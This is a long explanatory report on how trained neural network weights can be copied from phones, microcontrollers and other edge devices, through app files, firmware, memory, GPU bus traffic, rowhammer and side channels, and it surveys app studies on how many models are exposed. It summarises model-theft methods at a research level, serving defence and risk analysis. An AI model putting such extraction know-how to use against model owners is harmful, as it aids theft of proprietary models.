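# Copying neural networks from edge devices, and the case for running them on remote servers

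## What is a neural network on a device, and who can get at it?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at whose face is in it, through a long series of multiplications and additions. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers it multiplies by. During training, the network runs on many examples, and the algorithm keeps adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the network's errors. The final numbers are the network's weights, and they determine what it computes.

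Companies ship such networks inside phone apps, browsers, cameras and cars. An edge device is a machine in the user's possession that runs the network itself. The model owner is the company or person who trained the network or holds the rights to it, and the device owner is whoever physically controls the machine. Shipping the network gives its weights to every device owner. The alternative is remote inference, where the network stays on the provider's servers and the device only sends inputs and receives outputs. Security researchers have spent several years studying how easily device owners can copy the weights and what model owners can do about it.

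### Weights, architecture and inference

A network does its arithmetic in layers. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write a single layer as g(Aa + B). Here a is the list of input numbers, A holds the weights, and B holds the biases, a second set of learned numbers that people often count as weights. The operation g is fixed, and is commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

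In a toy network with all its biases at zero, the input is two measurements of an image, 3 and 1. The first layer has two units. One has weights 2 and −1, so it computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The other has weights 1 and −4, so it computes 1 × 3 − 4 × 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output layer has weights 0.5 and 3, so the answer is 0.5 × 5 + 3 × 0 = 2.5. An app that reports a face whenever the answer is above 2 would report one here.

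Inference is running a trained model on new input to get an output, as when this network takes 3 and 1 and produces 2.5. The weights are the six numbers 2, −1, 1, −4, 0.5 and 3. The architecture is the types, sizes and order of the layers, which here are two inputs, a layer of two units with a ReLU, and one output. Someone who knew only the architecture could not tell what this network does. If the −1 were −4, the same architecture would produce 1 for the same image, which means no face.

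Real networks have far more weights, and their number largely determines the size of the file. Three billion weights take up 6 GB at 16 bits each, since a byte is 8 bits, and 1.5 GB at 4 bits each. Developers shrink models by quantization, rounding the weights so that each needs fewer bits (4 bits can distinguish only 16 values). *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) gives roughly 3 billion parameters, the usual word for weights and biases together, for the language model that Apple puts on its devices. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* reports that Apple compressed all but one layer of this model to 2 bits per weight, which would bring it to a little over 0.75 GB.

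According to *Mobile AI is different* (Separate Concerns, 2026), an engineer's account, a developer cannot reliably use more than about 2 GB of memory even on a phone with 8 GB. Models for phones therefore have to be small, which also makes them easy to copy, since a 1.5 GB file is about the size of a film download.

### From the training servers to the phone

According to *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), app developers, or specialist firms that sell to them, usually train the model on servers with plenty of computing power. Developers then convert it into a format for small machines and either ship it inside the app's installation package or have the app download it later to keep the package small. Google lists the steps as convert, quantize and deploy on *Build once, run everywhere*, the home page of LiteRT, its software for running models on devices. It claims more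 than 250,000 applications for LiteRT.

Google's browser Chrome starts downloading Gemini Nano, a small language model, when a website first calls a feature that needs it, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). Chrome estimates the speed of the computer's graphics processor to choose between a larger version (for example, 4 billion parameters) and a smaller one (2 billion). Every update is a complete new download. On desktop computers, the model arrives as a multi-gigabyte file named weights.bin, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). Android Authority reports that Google has since confirmed an installed size of about 4 GB.

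The weights sit in the device's storage, usually flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. To run the model, the device copies weights from storage into working memory, where a processor can reach them quickly. Usually it copies all of them. But the larger of the two on-device models that Apple announced in 2026 keeps its full 20 billion parameters in flash, and the device loads only part of them, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time. A snapshot of working memory would therefore miss most of that model.

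The arithmetic then runs on the main processor (CPU), the graphics processor (GPU) or a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip specialised for this kind of calculation. Phones differ so much that the software often has to prepare the model on the device itself for its particular chip. Separate Concerns reports that this can take over a minute. Developers can do some of this preparation beforehand. Google's *LiteRT* describes compiling a model for specific chips and having Google's app store deliver it to compatible phones.

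The weights are always in the device's storage, and they are also in memory whenever the model runs. Some owners encrypt the stored file, but Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TZ-LLM* that the weights are still at risk during inference, when they are unencrypted in memory.

Under remote inference, the app sends the same photograph over the network to the provider's server. The server has the weights in memory, does the arithmetic there, and returns the 2.5, or perhaps just the word "face". The weights never leave the provider's machines. One reason developers like to run models locally is that the photograph then stays on the user's device.

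The largest models are too big for ordinary smartphones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) associates remote inference with models of hundreds of billions of parameters. At 4 bits each, 200 billion weights take 100 GB, and Wang and colleagues put the memory of ordinary smartphones at 24 GB or less. The choice between device and server arises mainly for models that would fit on either. Apple's 2026 family has two models that run on devices and three that run on servers.

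### Hiding a model from the owner of the machine

Most computer security assumes that a machine's owner wants to keep intruders out, but when a neural network runs on a device, the device's owner may be the attacker. This is usually called a man-at-the-end attack. *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (Basile, De Sutter and colleagues, 2023) describes such an attacker as having full control of the machine and being able to study its software at leisure.

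Ordinary encryption is poorly suited to protecting a neural network on a device. It protects a message from eavesdroppers and relies on the recipient to keep the key private. Here the recipient is the potential attacker, yet their machine needs usable weights to run the network. Basile and colleagues note that cryptographers have techniques with strong guarantees, but these slow software down by orders of magnitude and are rarely practical. Developers instead use defences meant to delay attackers and make attacks unprofitable. Because the attacker controls everything else on the machine, the defender can put these defences only inside the software itself or on a remote server.

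An app may have ten million users, and even if nearly all of them have no interest in its weights, a single one can copy them and pass them on. The attacker may not even own the phone. Wang and colleagues also worry about a malicious app that compromises the phone's operating system. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on attacks and defences, singles out theft of the entire model as a threat that is easier to carry out on a device. An attacker with physical access or privileged software access can copy the whole model from storage.

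Researchers classify attackers by what they can see. An attacker with white-box access can see a model's weights and architecture. One with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, as customers of remote inference normally do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "white-box" more broadly, for an attacker who also knows the training data, but training data does not normally ship with an app. An attacker who cannot open the model file may still learn something by measuring the chip's side channels, which are physical traces of computation, such as power use or electromagnetic emission, that reveal something about the data being processed.

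The main hardware defense is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor whose contents the rest of the device should be unable to read. TrustZone, the version from the chip designer Arm, is common on phones. It runs a small trusted system alongside the normal operating system, and the hardware blocks the normal operating system and its apps from accessing the trusted system's memory. *Amulet* (2025) describes running models inside TEEs as a mainstream approach that can solve the problem "under ideal circumstances".

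Copying a model from a device doesn't matter if the model is already public, like Gemma 4 and Llama 3.2, which Google offers in a form ready for devices. But a company can make a proprietary model by training a public one, called the base model, further on private data. Only the changes from that extra training are secret.

### What a copier ends up with

Model extraction means obtaining a model's weights, its architecture or a working imitation of it without the owner's permission. Studies of model extraction differ in which of these they recover, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

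Someone who reads the weights out of a device's storage or memory gets an exact copy of the network, meaning one with the same weights. Someone with only black-box access generally cannot get one because, as Jagielski and colleagues explain, many sets of weights produce identical behaviour, so no number of queries can reveal which set the owner has. In the toy network above, for example, multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10, to 20 and −10, and dividing its outgoing weight by 10, to 0.05, leaves the output unchanged for every image. For the example image, the unit now computes 50 instead of 5, and the output layer still computes 0.05 × 50 = 2.5.

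A thief may not need the exact weights, since a working copy with different weights performs about as well as the original on the same task. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish several grades of copy. The best is a functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same output as the original on every possible input. A high-fidelity copy agrees with the original, mistakes included, on most inputs of some relevant kind. The easiest to get is a merely accurate copy, which gives the right answer about as often as the original.

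Suppose a model that reads handwritten digits mistakes a certain sloppy 7 for a 1. A high-fidelity copy should make the same mistake, while a merely accurate copy may well read the 7 correctly. The accurate copy is fine for a rival who wants to sell a digit reader, but it is less useful to someone looking for adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered in small ways so that the original model gets them wrong.

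Some attacks recover only the architecture, and its value depends on the model. Jagielski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that finding a good architecture and training procedure often costs more than training the final model. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of large language models. It says that their structure is largely standard and often public, and that the provider's property lies in the weights. The newer view seems right for language models, but the architecture of a small network that engineers designed from scratch for a phone could still save a competitor real work. Even so, an architecture does nothing useful until somebody trains it, so recovering one falls well short of stealing a model.

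### The argument for remote inference

The case for keeping models off devices has four steps:

1. Device owners can copy the weights of a model that runs on their device.
2. Copying does harm.
3. Protection on the device is incomplete.
4. Therefore valuable models should stay on servers.

Only experiments can show whether people can copy weights, and the answer may well differ between a file in an app package and a chip inside a sealed camera. Sun and colleagues list three harms from a leaked model: the developer loses its research investment, it loses its edge over competitors, and attackers get help bypassing the model, for example to pass a fingerprint check. *CloakLM* (2026) adds that a competitor can reuse or serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost.

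The claim about incomplete protection proves less than it seems to, because protection that only delays an attacker is often good enough. Basile and colleagues say that delay is the purpose of software protection. Imperfect protection may be enough for a model that would cost less to retrain than to steal. That is presumably why the conclusion covers only valuable models, though it does not specify how valuable they must be.

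The conclusion also depends on two assumptions that the steps leave out. The first is that weights are safer on a server. This needs its own evidence, given that *CloakLM* is a defence against the theft of weights from the GPUs that serve a model. The second is that moving to a server harms the owner less than copying would. A model that spots pedestrians from a moving car cannot realistically wait for a reply over the network, however valuable its weights are.

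## How can weights be read from a device's storage, firmware and memory?

The first step of the argument for remote inference is that device owners can copy the weights. How hard this is depends on where the weights are and what form they are in. There are four main places to look:

- The app's installation package, or the files it leaves on the device. Anyone who can download the app can get these.
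- The firmware image, the single block of software that a small device such as a sensor runs from. The model is usually part of it.
- Working memory, while the model runs.
- The connections that carry weights between the processor, the memory and any separate accelerator, such as a graphics card.

*SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on copying models from devices, divides the field similarly but adds attacks that need only black-box access.

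Security engineers also distinguish three states of data. Data at rest is in storage, data in transit is moving between machines, and data in use is in memory while a program works on it. A model in an app package is in transit while the phone downloads it and at rest once it arrives. When the app runs the model, the weights are in use, even while they move between chips inside the device.

### Why encrypting the file is not enough

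Encrypting a model file takes a developer little effort. Apple's tools require a key and one extra setting when building the app, which then loads the encrypted model like any other, according to Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App*. When the model loads, the device fetches the key and stores it securely, according to an answer to *CoreML encrypted model key with limited network access* on Apple's developer forum. *Encrypting Core ML models*, part of a Packt programming book, describes how the app then decrypts the model and loads the decrypted version into memory.

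This protects the model at rest and in transit, because someone who opens the app package or intercepts the download can't use the file without the key. The processor needs the real weights to run the model, though, so encryption can't protect them in use. In the toy network, the first unit used the weights 2 and −1 to turn the inputs 3 and 1 into 5. Suppose the developer hides these weights by adding 57 and 31, so that the file holds 59 and 30. A processor that used the stored numbers would get 59 × 3 + 30 × 1 = 207, which is meaningless. To get 5, it must first subtract 57 and 31, and then anyone who can look inside the machine can read 2 and −1. Real ciphers are far stronger than this but have the same problem. Homomorphic encryption does allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but Tsiatsikas and colleagues list high computational overhead as its drawback.

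Adding more layers of encryption doesn't help. Sun and colleagues found a loan app that encrypted each of its models, bundled them together and encrypted the bundle again. They still recovered the unencrypted models from memory, as they did with another app that encrypted both its models and the code that ran them. Apps also tended to leave the decrypted copy in memory after they had finished with it, but erasing it sooner would only shorten the time available to copy it.

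A developer can at least control which apps can use the key. On Samsung phones with the Knox security system, a service checks the name, version and developer of the app that asks for a model, according to Samsung's *Encrypt and execute model*. The service then obtains the key through a separate trusted applet. This should keep other apps from loading the model. The phone's owner may still be able to see the decrypted weights, depending on where the model runs, and hiding them would take something like a trusted execution environment (TEE).

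Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors whose apps had leaked models, and five replied. Two vendors that shipped unencrypted models said they had no practical way to protect them, and one was waiting for better hardware support.

File encryption still seems worth having, because it forces a copier to inspect a running program instead of just opening a file. That takes more skill and doesn't always work. Tsiatsikas and colleagues, citing Nayan and colleagues, report that methods for reading models out of memory often succeed in a laboratory but fail on real apps.

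### Firmware on small chips

Microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers inside sensors and wearables, have much less room for defences than phones. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the risks to neural networks on these chips. One of its example boards has 640 KB of memory, while a Samsung Galaxy S24 phone has 8 GB, more than 12,000 times as much. These devices often have no full operating system, and the program and the model form one firmware image, so anyone who obtains the image also gets the weights.

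The easiest way to read a device's memory is often through a debugging port, an electrical connection that engineers use to program and test the chip. If the manufacturer leaves the port open, someone holding the device may be able to use it. Huckelberry and colleagues cite earlier research that extracted data from three Amazon products and several devices from Google, LG, Samsung and Asus, through debugging ports or directly from the storage chips. That research concerned firmware in general rather than neural networks, but copying the memory would also copy any model stored in it.

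Huckelberry and colleagues rate this kind of attack 4.6 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, which counts as medium. The attack is easy to carry out, but it scores lower because it requires physical access to the device. The score probably understates the risk to a model owner, since every customer has that access.

The main defence is readout protection, a setting that stops debugging ports from reading the chip's memory. On chips from STMicroelectronics, the highest level covers both storage and working memory while still allowing firmware updates. But on some of the lightest chips it covers only storage, so weights the program copies into working memory may remain readable. A related feature sets aside memory that the processor can run code from but nobody can read. On some small chips this covers at most 512 bytes, and it suits code better than weights, which the program must read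 as data.

With secure boot, the chip checks a digital signature on the firmware before running it. This keeps attackers from installing their own firmware, such as a version that sends out the model, but it doesn't hide the firmware already on the device. Huckelberry and colleagues consider secure boot cheap and readily available on common chips.

Encrypting the working memory as well would give stronger protection, but they think it is probably beyond chips of this size, because constant encryption and decryption take time, power and chip area. A network that detects spoken keywords can take up 216 KB of a device's 320 KB of memory and 687 KB of its 1 MB of storage, and everything else has to fit in what remains. A compact version of AES, the standard cipher, needs less than 1 KB of code and runs in microseconds, so a small device can probably encrypt its stored firmware even if it can't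 encrypt its memory.

Firmware updates are a separate weakness that is easier to fix. Huckelberry and colleagues describe one update system, Minerva, that sends new firmware by radio without encryption, so someone listening nearby could copy the model without touching the device. SUIT, a newer internet standard, verifies the sender by default and makes encryption optional. One implementation of SUIT takes about 55 KB of storage, including the networking and cryptographic code.

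Few studies examine how weights can be read from a device's storage, firmware and memory. Huckelberry and colleagues counted around 347 publications on machine learning for microcontrollers from 2015 to 2023, and only 9 of them dealt with security.

### Two experiments on desktop computers

The best-known demonstrations of copying weights while they are in use come from desktop hardware. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) copied models from the link between a computer and its graphics card. Their example was a company that sells its model inside a machine for an annual fee, which customers could avoid by copying the model. They assumed that the computer and the card were each well protected, for example by disk encryption and a TEE. But the computer has to send the weights to the card, and the link carried them unencrypted.

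The attack required physical access to the machine, because Zhu and colleagues had to attach a laboratory instrument to record the traffic while the model processed a single image. Only 1% to 2% of the recorded packets were useful, and Nvidia had not published their format, so the researchers first had to do extensive work to learn how the card receives commands. Reconstructing a model then took 5 to 17 minutes.

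The tests covered three Nvidia desktop cards (the GeForce GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti) and three image classifiers, with about 270,000, 540,000 and 15 million parameters. On 10,000 test images, the copies scored 91.45%, 98.25% and 93.59%, the same as the originals. The copies lacked only the dropout layers, which switch off random units during training and do nothing during inference.

One limit was the instrument's memory, which was slightly too small to hold the traffic from a 500 MB model, although Zhu and colleagues pointed out that larger instruments existed. Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues (2021) observe in *DeepSteal* that encrypting the link would stop the attack, which is a more serious limit, but ordinary graphics cards could not encrypt it in 2020. Phones usually have the graphics processor on the same chip as the main processor, so they have no such link to record. Zhu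 and colleagues expected their method to work on other hardware, including phones with AI accelerators, but they didn't test it there.

Rakin and colleagues ran a program with no special privileges on the same computer as the model, and needed no physical access. The program exploited rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which repeated access to one row of cells can flip bits in a neighbouring row. Whether a bit flips depends on the bits around it, so the program could infer some of the bits in the model's weights by checking for flips in its own part of memory.

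The computer had an Intel i5-4570 processor and 8 GB of older DDR3 memory. The main target was ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million 8-bit weights. Rakin and colleagues mainly sought the top bit of each weight, which shows whether the weight is negative and narrows down its value more than any other bit. They eventually recovered about 90% of these bits. Then they trained a substitute network, keeping each weight within the range consistent with the leaked bits. They assumed the attacker already knew the architecture and had about 8% of the training images.

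| Time spent on leaking top bits | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| None (architecture only) | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| 3.9 days | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| 7.8 days | 85.4% | 87.0% |
| 10.4 days | 88.7% | 90.6% |

The original scored 93.2%, so this copy worked fairly well. Trying to recover all the bits took 17.3 days and raised accuracy only to 89.2%. The copy that took 10.4 days was also useful for making adversarial examples. The original classified only 2.2% of them correctly, compared with 62.6% of those made with the copy that reproduced only the architecture.

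Nayan and colleagues reproduced *DeepSteal* from its published code, while the code for *Hermes Attack* was not open. But *DeepSteal* has little bearing on phones, because it assumes a machine that several customers share, which is much closer to a server. A device owner with full control of the machine does not need to spend ten days inferring bits.

### Results on edge devices

On edge devices, the simplest method may be to read the memory directly. In *Tessera*, Naskar (2026) tried this on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and cameras. The main processor and the accelerator on such a device share one memory. With administrator rights, Naskar recovered every byte of the weights of three models (two for images and one for language) without exploiting any security flaw.

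This result is less alarming than it sounds, because Naskar ran the models in ordinary software with no protection, and the buyer of a sealed camera may not have administrator rights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) considers edge devices that have no accessible interface for reading the weights. According to that paper, no earlier attack had recovered all the layers of a realistic trained model from an edge device. Naskar's result and the models that Sun and colleagues took from phone apps are counterexamples, but the claim is plausible for devices that give their owners no way to read the memory, where attackers would have to rely on side channels.

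Naskar proposes keeping the weights encrypted in shared memory and decrypting them only on their way into the accelerator's internal memory, which the main processor can't read. Existing memory encryption would be slow for this because it works on pages of 4,096 bytes, so an accelerator that needs 128 bytes has to fetch 32 times as much. Naskar's design would decrypt 64 bytes at a time, and he estimates that it would lose only 1.6% of the memory's maximum speed. He based that estimate on calculation and on measurements of existing processors, since nobody had yet built the chip. The design doesn't address attacks that open up the chip or measure its side channels.

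### Obfuscated and compiled models

Some developers try to make a model hard to understand rather than hard to obtain. They strip layer names from the file, invent their own file format, or compile the model into program code. These changes need not affect what the model computes. A compiled version of the toy network might contain no labels or recognisable layers, only instructions to multiply and add. A copier might struggle to work out its architecture, but could still run it on the inputs 3 and 1 and get 2.5.

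Sun and colleagues therefore counted only encrypted models as protected in their study of mobile apps. They also note that a private file format stops protecting a model once its documentation leaks or someone reverse-engineers it.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeMistify, a 2024 research system that reuses a model together with the parts of the app needed to run it, without anyone having to understand how the model works. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular mobile apps (83%), even though some of them used encryption and obfuscation.

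Compilation makes it harder to modify a model or study its weaknesses. Phone formats often leave out what is needed for further training, and compilers merge layers in ways that hide the original design. Researchers have partly undone this. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, a system called REOM converted 92.6% of 244 models in TensorFlow Lite, a common phone format, back into a form that can be inspected and tested. Another, REDLC, recovered 18 compiled models with 99% accuracy, although these were common designs and an unusual one might be harder to recover.

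The developer of one malware detector that Sun and colleagues examined left the model file unencrypted and encrypted the list of inputs instead. The model took as input more than a thousand facts about an app, such as the permissions it requested, and the weights would be useless to a thief who didn't know which facts those were. But the detector had to decrypt the list to use it, and Sun and colleagues recovered that too.

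## How many shipped apps leave their models open to copying?

Sun and colleagues recovered a handful of models from real phone apps, but those successes could be due to a few careless developers. To learn how common the problem is, several research groups have collected thousands of apps and examined how each one stores its models. The share of apps or models they found exposed ranges from about a third to more than four fifths, largely because the groups measured different things.

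### The first survey

Xu, Liu and colleagues carried out the first survey of this kind in *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2019). In September 2018 they downloaded the 500 most popular free apps in each of Google Play's 33 categories, 16,500 in total, and searched them for traces of the common software for running neural networks. They found 211 apps with neural networks, up from 166 in a similar sample three months earlier. These made up only 1.3% of the apps but accounted for 11.9% of all the downloads.

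Xu and colleagues were able to check 120 models for protection. Developers had encrypted 23 of them (19%) and obfuscated another 24, for example by removing layer names. The other 73 (61%) had neither protection. The true number of encrypted models may be lower than 23, because the researchers also counted models in private formats that the usual software could not open.

However, these models came only from the 71 apps, out of 211, in which the researchers found model files. Some of the other 140 apps may download their models later, but others may hide them well, so the share of unprotected models across all 211 apps was probably lower than 61%.

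### Android apps in the US and China

Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 Android apps. Of these, 12,711 were apps labelled new or trending on Google Play, and the rest were recently updated apps from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. They found 1,468 apps (3.1%) that ran models on the device.

To tell whether a model file was encrypted, the researchers measured its entropy, which is highest when all 256 possible byte values appear equally often. A file that used only two byte values, in equal numbers, would have an entropy of 1 bit per byte. Encrypted data looks random, so its entropy is close to the maximum of 8. Unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. The researchers set the threshold for encryption at 7.99, after ruling out compressed files, which also score high.

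| Store | Apps with models | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Share unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 178 | 47 | 131 | 74% |
| Tencent My App | 159 | 78 | 81 | 51% |
| 360 Mobile Assistant | 1,131 | 741 | 390 | 34% |
| Total | 1,468 | 866 | 602 | 41% |

The counts for each store come from the slides that Sun and colleagues presented with the paper. The paper gives 59% as the encrypted share for Tencent's store, but 78 of 159 is 49%. Most of the 602 unencrypted apps had more than 10 million installations, so popular apps can also leave their models unprotected.

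Chinese apps look much better protected than American ones. Much of the difference seems to come from a few suppliers, though Sun and colleagues suggest it might be due to greater awareness or higher risks. Many Chinese apps license their models from companies such as SenseTime, which sells face recognition software. About 79% of the apps that used SenseTime's software had encrypted models, compared with around 20% of those that used TensorFlow, Google's free framework. The same encrypted file often appears in many apps, and one SenseTime model was in 81. Counting each model once, the researchers found that 26% of models in Chinese apps were encrypted, compared with 23% of those in apps from Google Play. App developers in the two markets may therefore behave similarly, except that more Chinese developers buy from a supplier that encrypts its models.

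The result is also worse when counted by model instead of by app. Of the 6,522 models, 4,254 (65%) were unencrypted, although the paper gives the figure as 77%. Presumably some of the 866 apps that use encryption encrypt only some of their models.

The total of 1,468 apps is approximate because the detection software misses some apps. In a test that included 219 apps known to run models, it missed 30, or 14%. The paper reports a false negative rate of 6.8% because it divides by all 438 apps in the test, half of which had no models. Most of the missed apps used unpopular frameworks, and nobody knows whether those apps protect their models better or worse than the rest.

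### Trying to recover the encrypted models

Sun and colleagues then tried to recover models from 82 of the 866 apps that appeared to encrypt them. They took 23 at random from Google Play, about half of those available there, and picked 59 from the Chinese stores, favouring popular models and a variety of apps.

The researchers could look for the decrypted model in memory only after the app had run it, and usually they could not get it to run. Many of the Chinese apps were for banking or loans and required a local bank account or phone number. The researchers allowed two hours for each app. They got the model to run in 29 apps and recovered it from 18 of those.

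| Stage | Apps | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 82 | 100% |
| Model ran | 29 | 35% |
| Model recovered | 18 | 22% |

The success rate was 18 out of 29, or 62%. The paper prints 66%, and *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on reconstructing compiled models, repeats the 66%. Both papers also overgeneralize by applying the rate to protected apps in general, since it covers only apps that the researchers could get working, and most of the sample was not random.

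The 22% isn't a good estimate either, because the researchers never really tested the 53 apps whose models didn't run. The 11 failures also don't show that those apps had strong protection. Sun and colleagues used simple tools to show what a knowledgeable but not especially skilled attacker could do, and they attributed the failures to the limits of those tools.

The random sample from Google Play also gives a rough check on the entropy test. Of the 23 apps, two did not use encryption and one did not use a neural network. If those errors are typical, the true number of apps with encrypted models is somewhat below 866.

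The 18 successes affected far more than 18 apps, because 347 apps contained the same encrypted models. The paper describes this as 43% of the apps with protected models, but 347 of 866 is 40%. The researchers did not break into all 347, but a thief who recovers a shared model from one app has the model that the others use. A supplier's model is therefore only as safe as the weakest app that includes it, and the supplier may have little control over how its customers build their apps.

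### How the companies responded

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 vendors, including Google, Facebook, Tencent and SenseTime. Of the five that replied, four shipped unencrypted models. One of these four had not known that its models could leak, and another had not realised what a leak could do. The other two had no practical way to protect their models. One of them expected that malicious users might eventually get some model data, but thought they could not make practical use of it.

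The fifth vendor already encrypted its models, but it began discussing stronger protection internally and working with outside security companies. Seven vendors never replied, so these answers can't show how the whole industry sees the risk. But they suggest that a company may leave its models unencrypted either by oversight or by deliberate choice.

### Using a model without decrypting it

In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) started from a much larger collection of 427,471 top free apps from Google Play as of September 2021. Automatic searches found 2,207 apps that seemed to run models on the device. One person checked these by hand and discarded any that crashed, had garbled code or showed no relevant feature, which left 1,511 apps with 15,435 models. That is about 0.35% of the collection, compared with the 1.3% that Xu and colleagues found among the most popular apps. Popular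 apps seem to be much more likely to contain models, so a survey of popular apps can't give the rate for the whole store.

DeMistify runs a model through the app's own code. Ren and colleagues counted an attempt as successful when the model gave the same result as in normal use, and their success rate varied with how apps stored their models.

| How the app stores its models | Apps | Successfully reused |
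|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted, in a standard format | 401 | 272 (68%) |
| In a private format | 1,025 | 940 (92%) |
| Encrypted | 85 | 38 (45%) |
| Total | 1,511 | 1,250 (83%) |

(The paper prints 274 in the first row, but its own subtotals add up to 272, as does the overall total.)

Unencrypted models were harder to reuse than those in private formats, probably because DeMistify depends on the app's code and not on the model file, so it can fail even when the model is unencrypted. DeMistify failed on 129 apps with unencrypted models, but a thief could still copy the model files from them. Adding these apps to the successes gives 1,379 apps (91%) whose models an outsider could copy or reuse.

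Reusing a model is different from copying its weights. Someone who succeeds with DeMistify can send the model as many inputs as they like, but still needs the app to run it and may never see the weights. Ren and colleagues suggest that an attacker could run the app on a server and offer the model as a free service. That would hurt the owner, but a rival who wanted to train the model further or build it into another product would get much less from this than from an exact copy. The 83% is therefore not comparable with the 41% that Sun and colleagues reported.

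Encryption did seem to help, since the success rate was lowest for encrypted models. But only 85 apps used it, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Ren and colleagues examined 50 of the failures by hand and attributed them mainly to their own tools. In two cases, the app needed inputs they could not supply, such as an electrocardiogram. They also excluded apps whose code was too heavily protected for common tools to unpack, so the results don't apply to the most determined developers.

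### iPhone apps and Apple's own models

iPhone apps are harder to collect. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, gathered 2,907 of them by September 2022 and found 1,883 models in 334 apps. They started with 2,312 top free apps, of which 190 (8%) had models. Then they added apps that seemed likely to contain models, either because of their features or because the Android version had one. The overall rate of 11% is therefore too high for iPhone apps in general.

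Hu and colleagues did not report how many of these models were encrypted. The most common format was that of Core ML, Apple's framework for running models. The researchers considered Core ML models only partly open because outsiders would find it hard to extract the weights. But 62 of these models also appeared in the Android version of the same app, apparently with the same weights. The Android copies were in an openly documented Google format, so hiding the weights on the iPhone would do little to protect them.

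More recent work suggests Core ML hides less than earlier researchers thought. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) studied the models that Apple builds into its operating systems for tasks such as filtering text messages and predicting battery use. They collected 1,137 model files, mostly from system software that Apple distributes publicly. In 368 of these (32%), they found weights stored as plain numbers.

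Their software took a small sample from each weight file and checked whether it looked like ordinary 32-bit numbers. This test can err in both directions. In 43 of the 281 weight files that passed, every number in the sample was the same, which is weak evidence of real weights. Those 43 files made up about half of the exposed data. Quantized weights can fail the test without being any harder to read, so the other 68% of files are not necessarily protected. Agyemang and colleagues found no encryption that their software could recognise in any of the formats. Many of the 1,137 files are copies of the same model for different devices, so 32% is not a share of distinct models.

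Apple lets app developers encrypt their models, but apparently it doesn't consider its own system models worth encrypting. Agyemang and colleagues reported three other problems to Apple, including a model that crashes any program that loads it. Apple declined all three, saying they did not cross a security boundary. The reports did not cover the system models' exposed weights, so Apple has not said whether it objects to people reading them.

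### Apps with language models

These collections of third-party apps all date from 2022 or earlier, before language models became common on phones. In their review *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) still cite the four app surveys above when discussing model theft, and they name on-device generative AI as a subject for future research. They also conclude that many published attacks depend on strong assumptions about how developers deploy their models.

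Researchers who work on language models have cited the older figures, sometimes loosely. Wang and colleagues cite the 2021 conference version of the study by Sun and colleagues for the claim that most mobile apps leave their models completely unprotected. The study found this for 41% of apps, though it did find that most *models* were unencrypted.

*LM-Scout* (2025) surveys Android apps that use language models, but it measures unauthorized use of the models rather than copying. In 127 of 181 apps (70%), the developer had not properly stopped outsiders from using the model behind the app. Outsiders can send queries to these models at the developer's expense, but this does not give them any weights.

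A count of exposed language models would also need careful interpretation, because many of these models are public. *FlexServe* (2026) lists Llama, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Gemma among the small models that companies have released for phones. An app that ships one of these unchanged has no secret weights to protect.

The surveys also do not cover cameras, cars or sensors. Researchers can download thousands of apps automatically, but they would have to buy and examine each type of device separately.

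### Public models and actual theft

Public models also make the older surveys harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that over 60% of the models in apps were similar in structure to a model on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public library of trained models. The weights may still differ, since developers may have retrained the models. But some of the 602 apps with unencrypted models probably contain only models that anyone could download legally, and it is sensible to leave those unencrypted.

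The encrypted models that Sun and colleagues recovered are stronger evidence of a real problem, because someone had tried to protect them and about half came from commercial suppliers. They included models for recognising faces and reading identity cards, which companies pay to license.

These studies measure what people could copy and don't show whether anyone has done so. The closest thing to evidence of misuse involves the licence files that suppliers often ship with a model, which the software checks before decrypting the model. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which apps from different companies used the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies. They considered illegal use likely. A single contractor could also have built apps for several clients under one licence, and even a stolen licence would not mean that anyone had extracted the weights.

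The lack of confirmed thefts is not very reassuring, though. Some licences let an app run the model without contacting the supplier, and Sun and colleagues point out that the supplier then cannot count the devices using it. If a competitor copied such a model into its own app, the supplier might never find out.

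## Can power use and electromagnetic emissions reveal a model?

Surveys of phone apps cover models that people can copy by reading files or memory, but some devices allow neither. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) assume the manufacturer has blocked the debugging port and any reading back of the stored program. Someone with a measuring instrument can still learn nearly everything about a small network, but nobody has yet recovered a large model this way.

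### How a measurement can favour one weight over another

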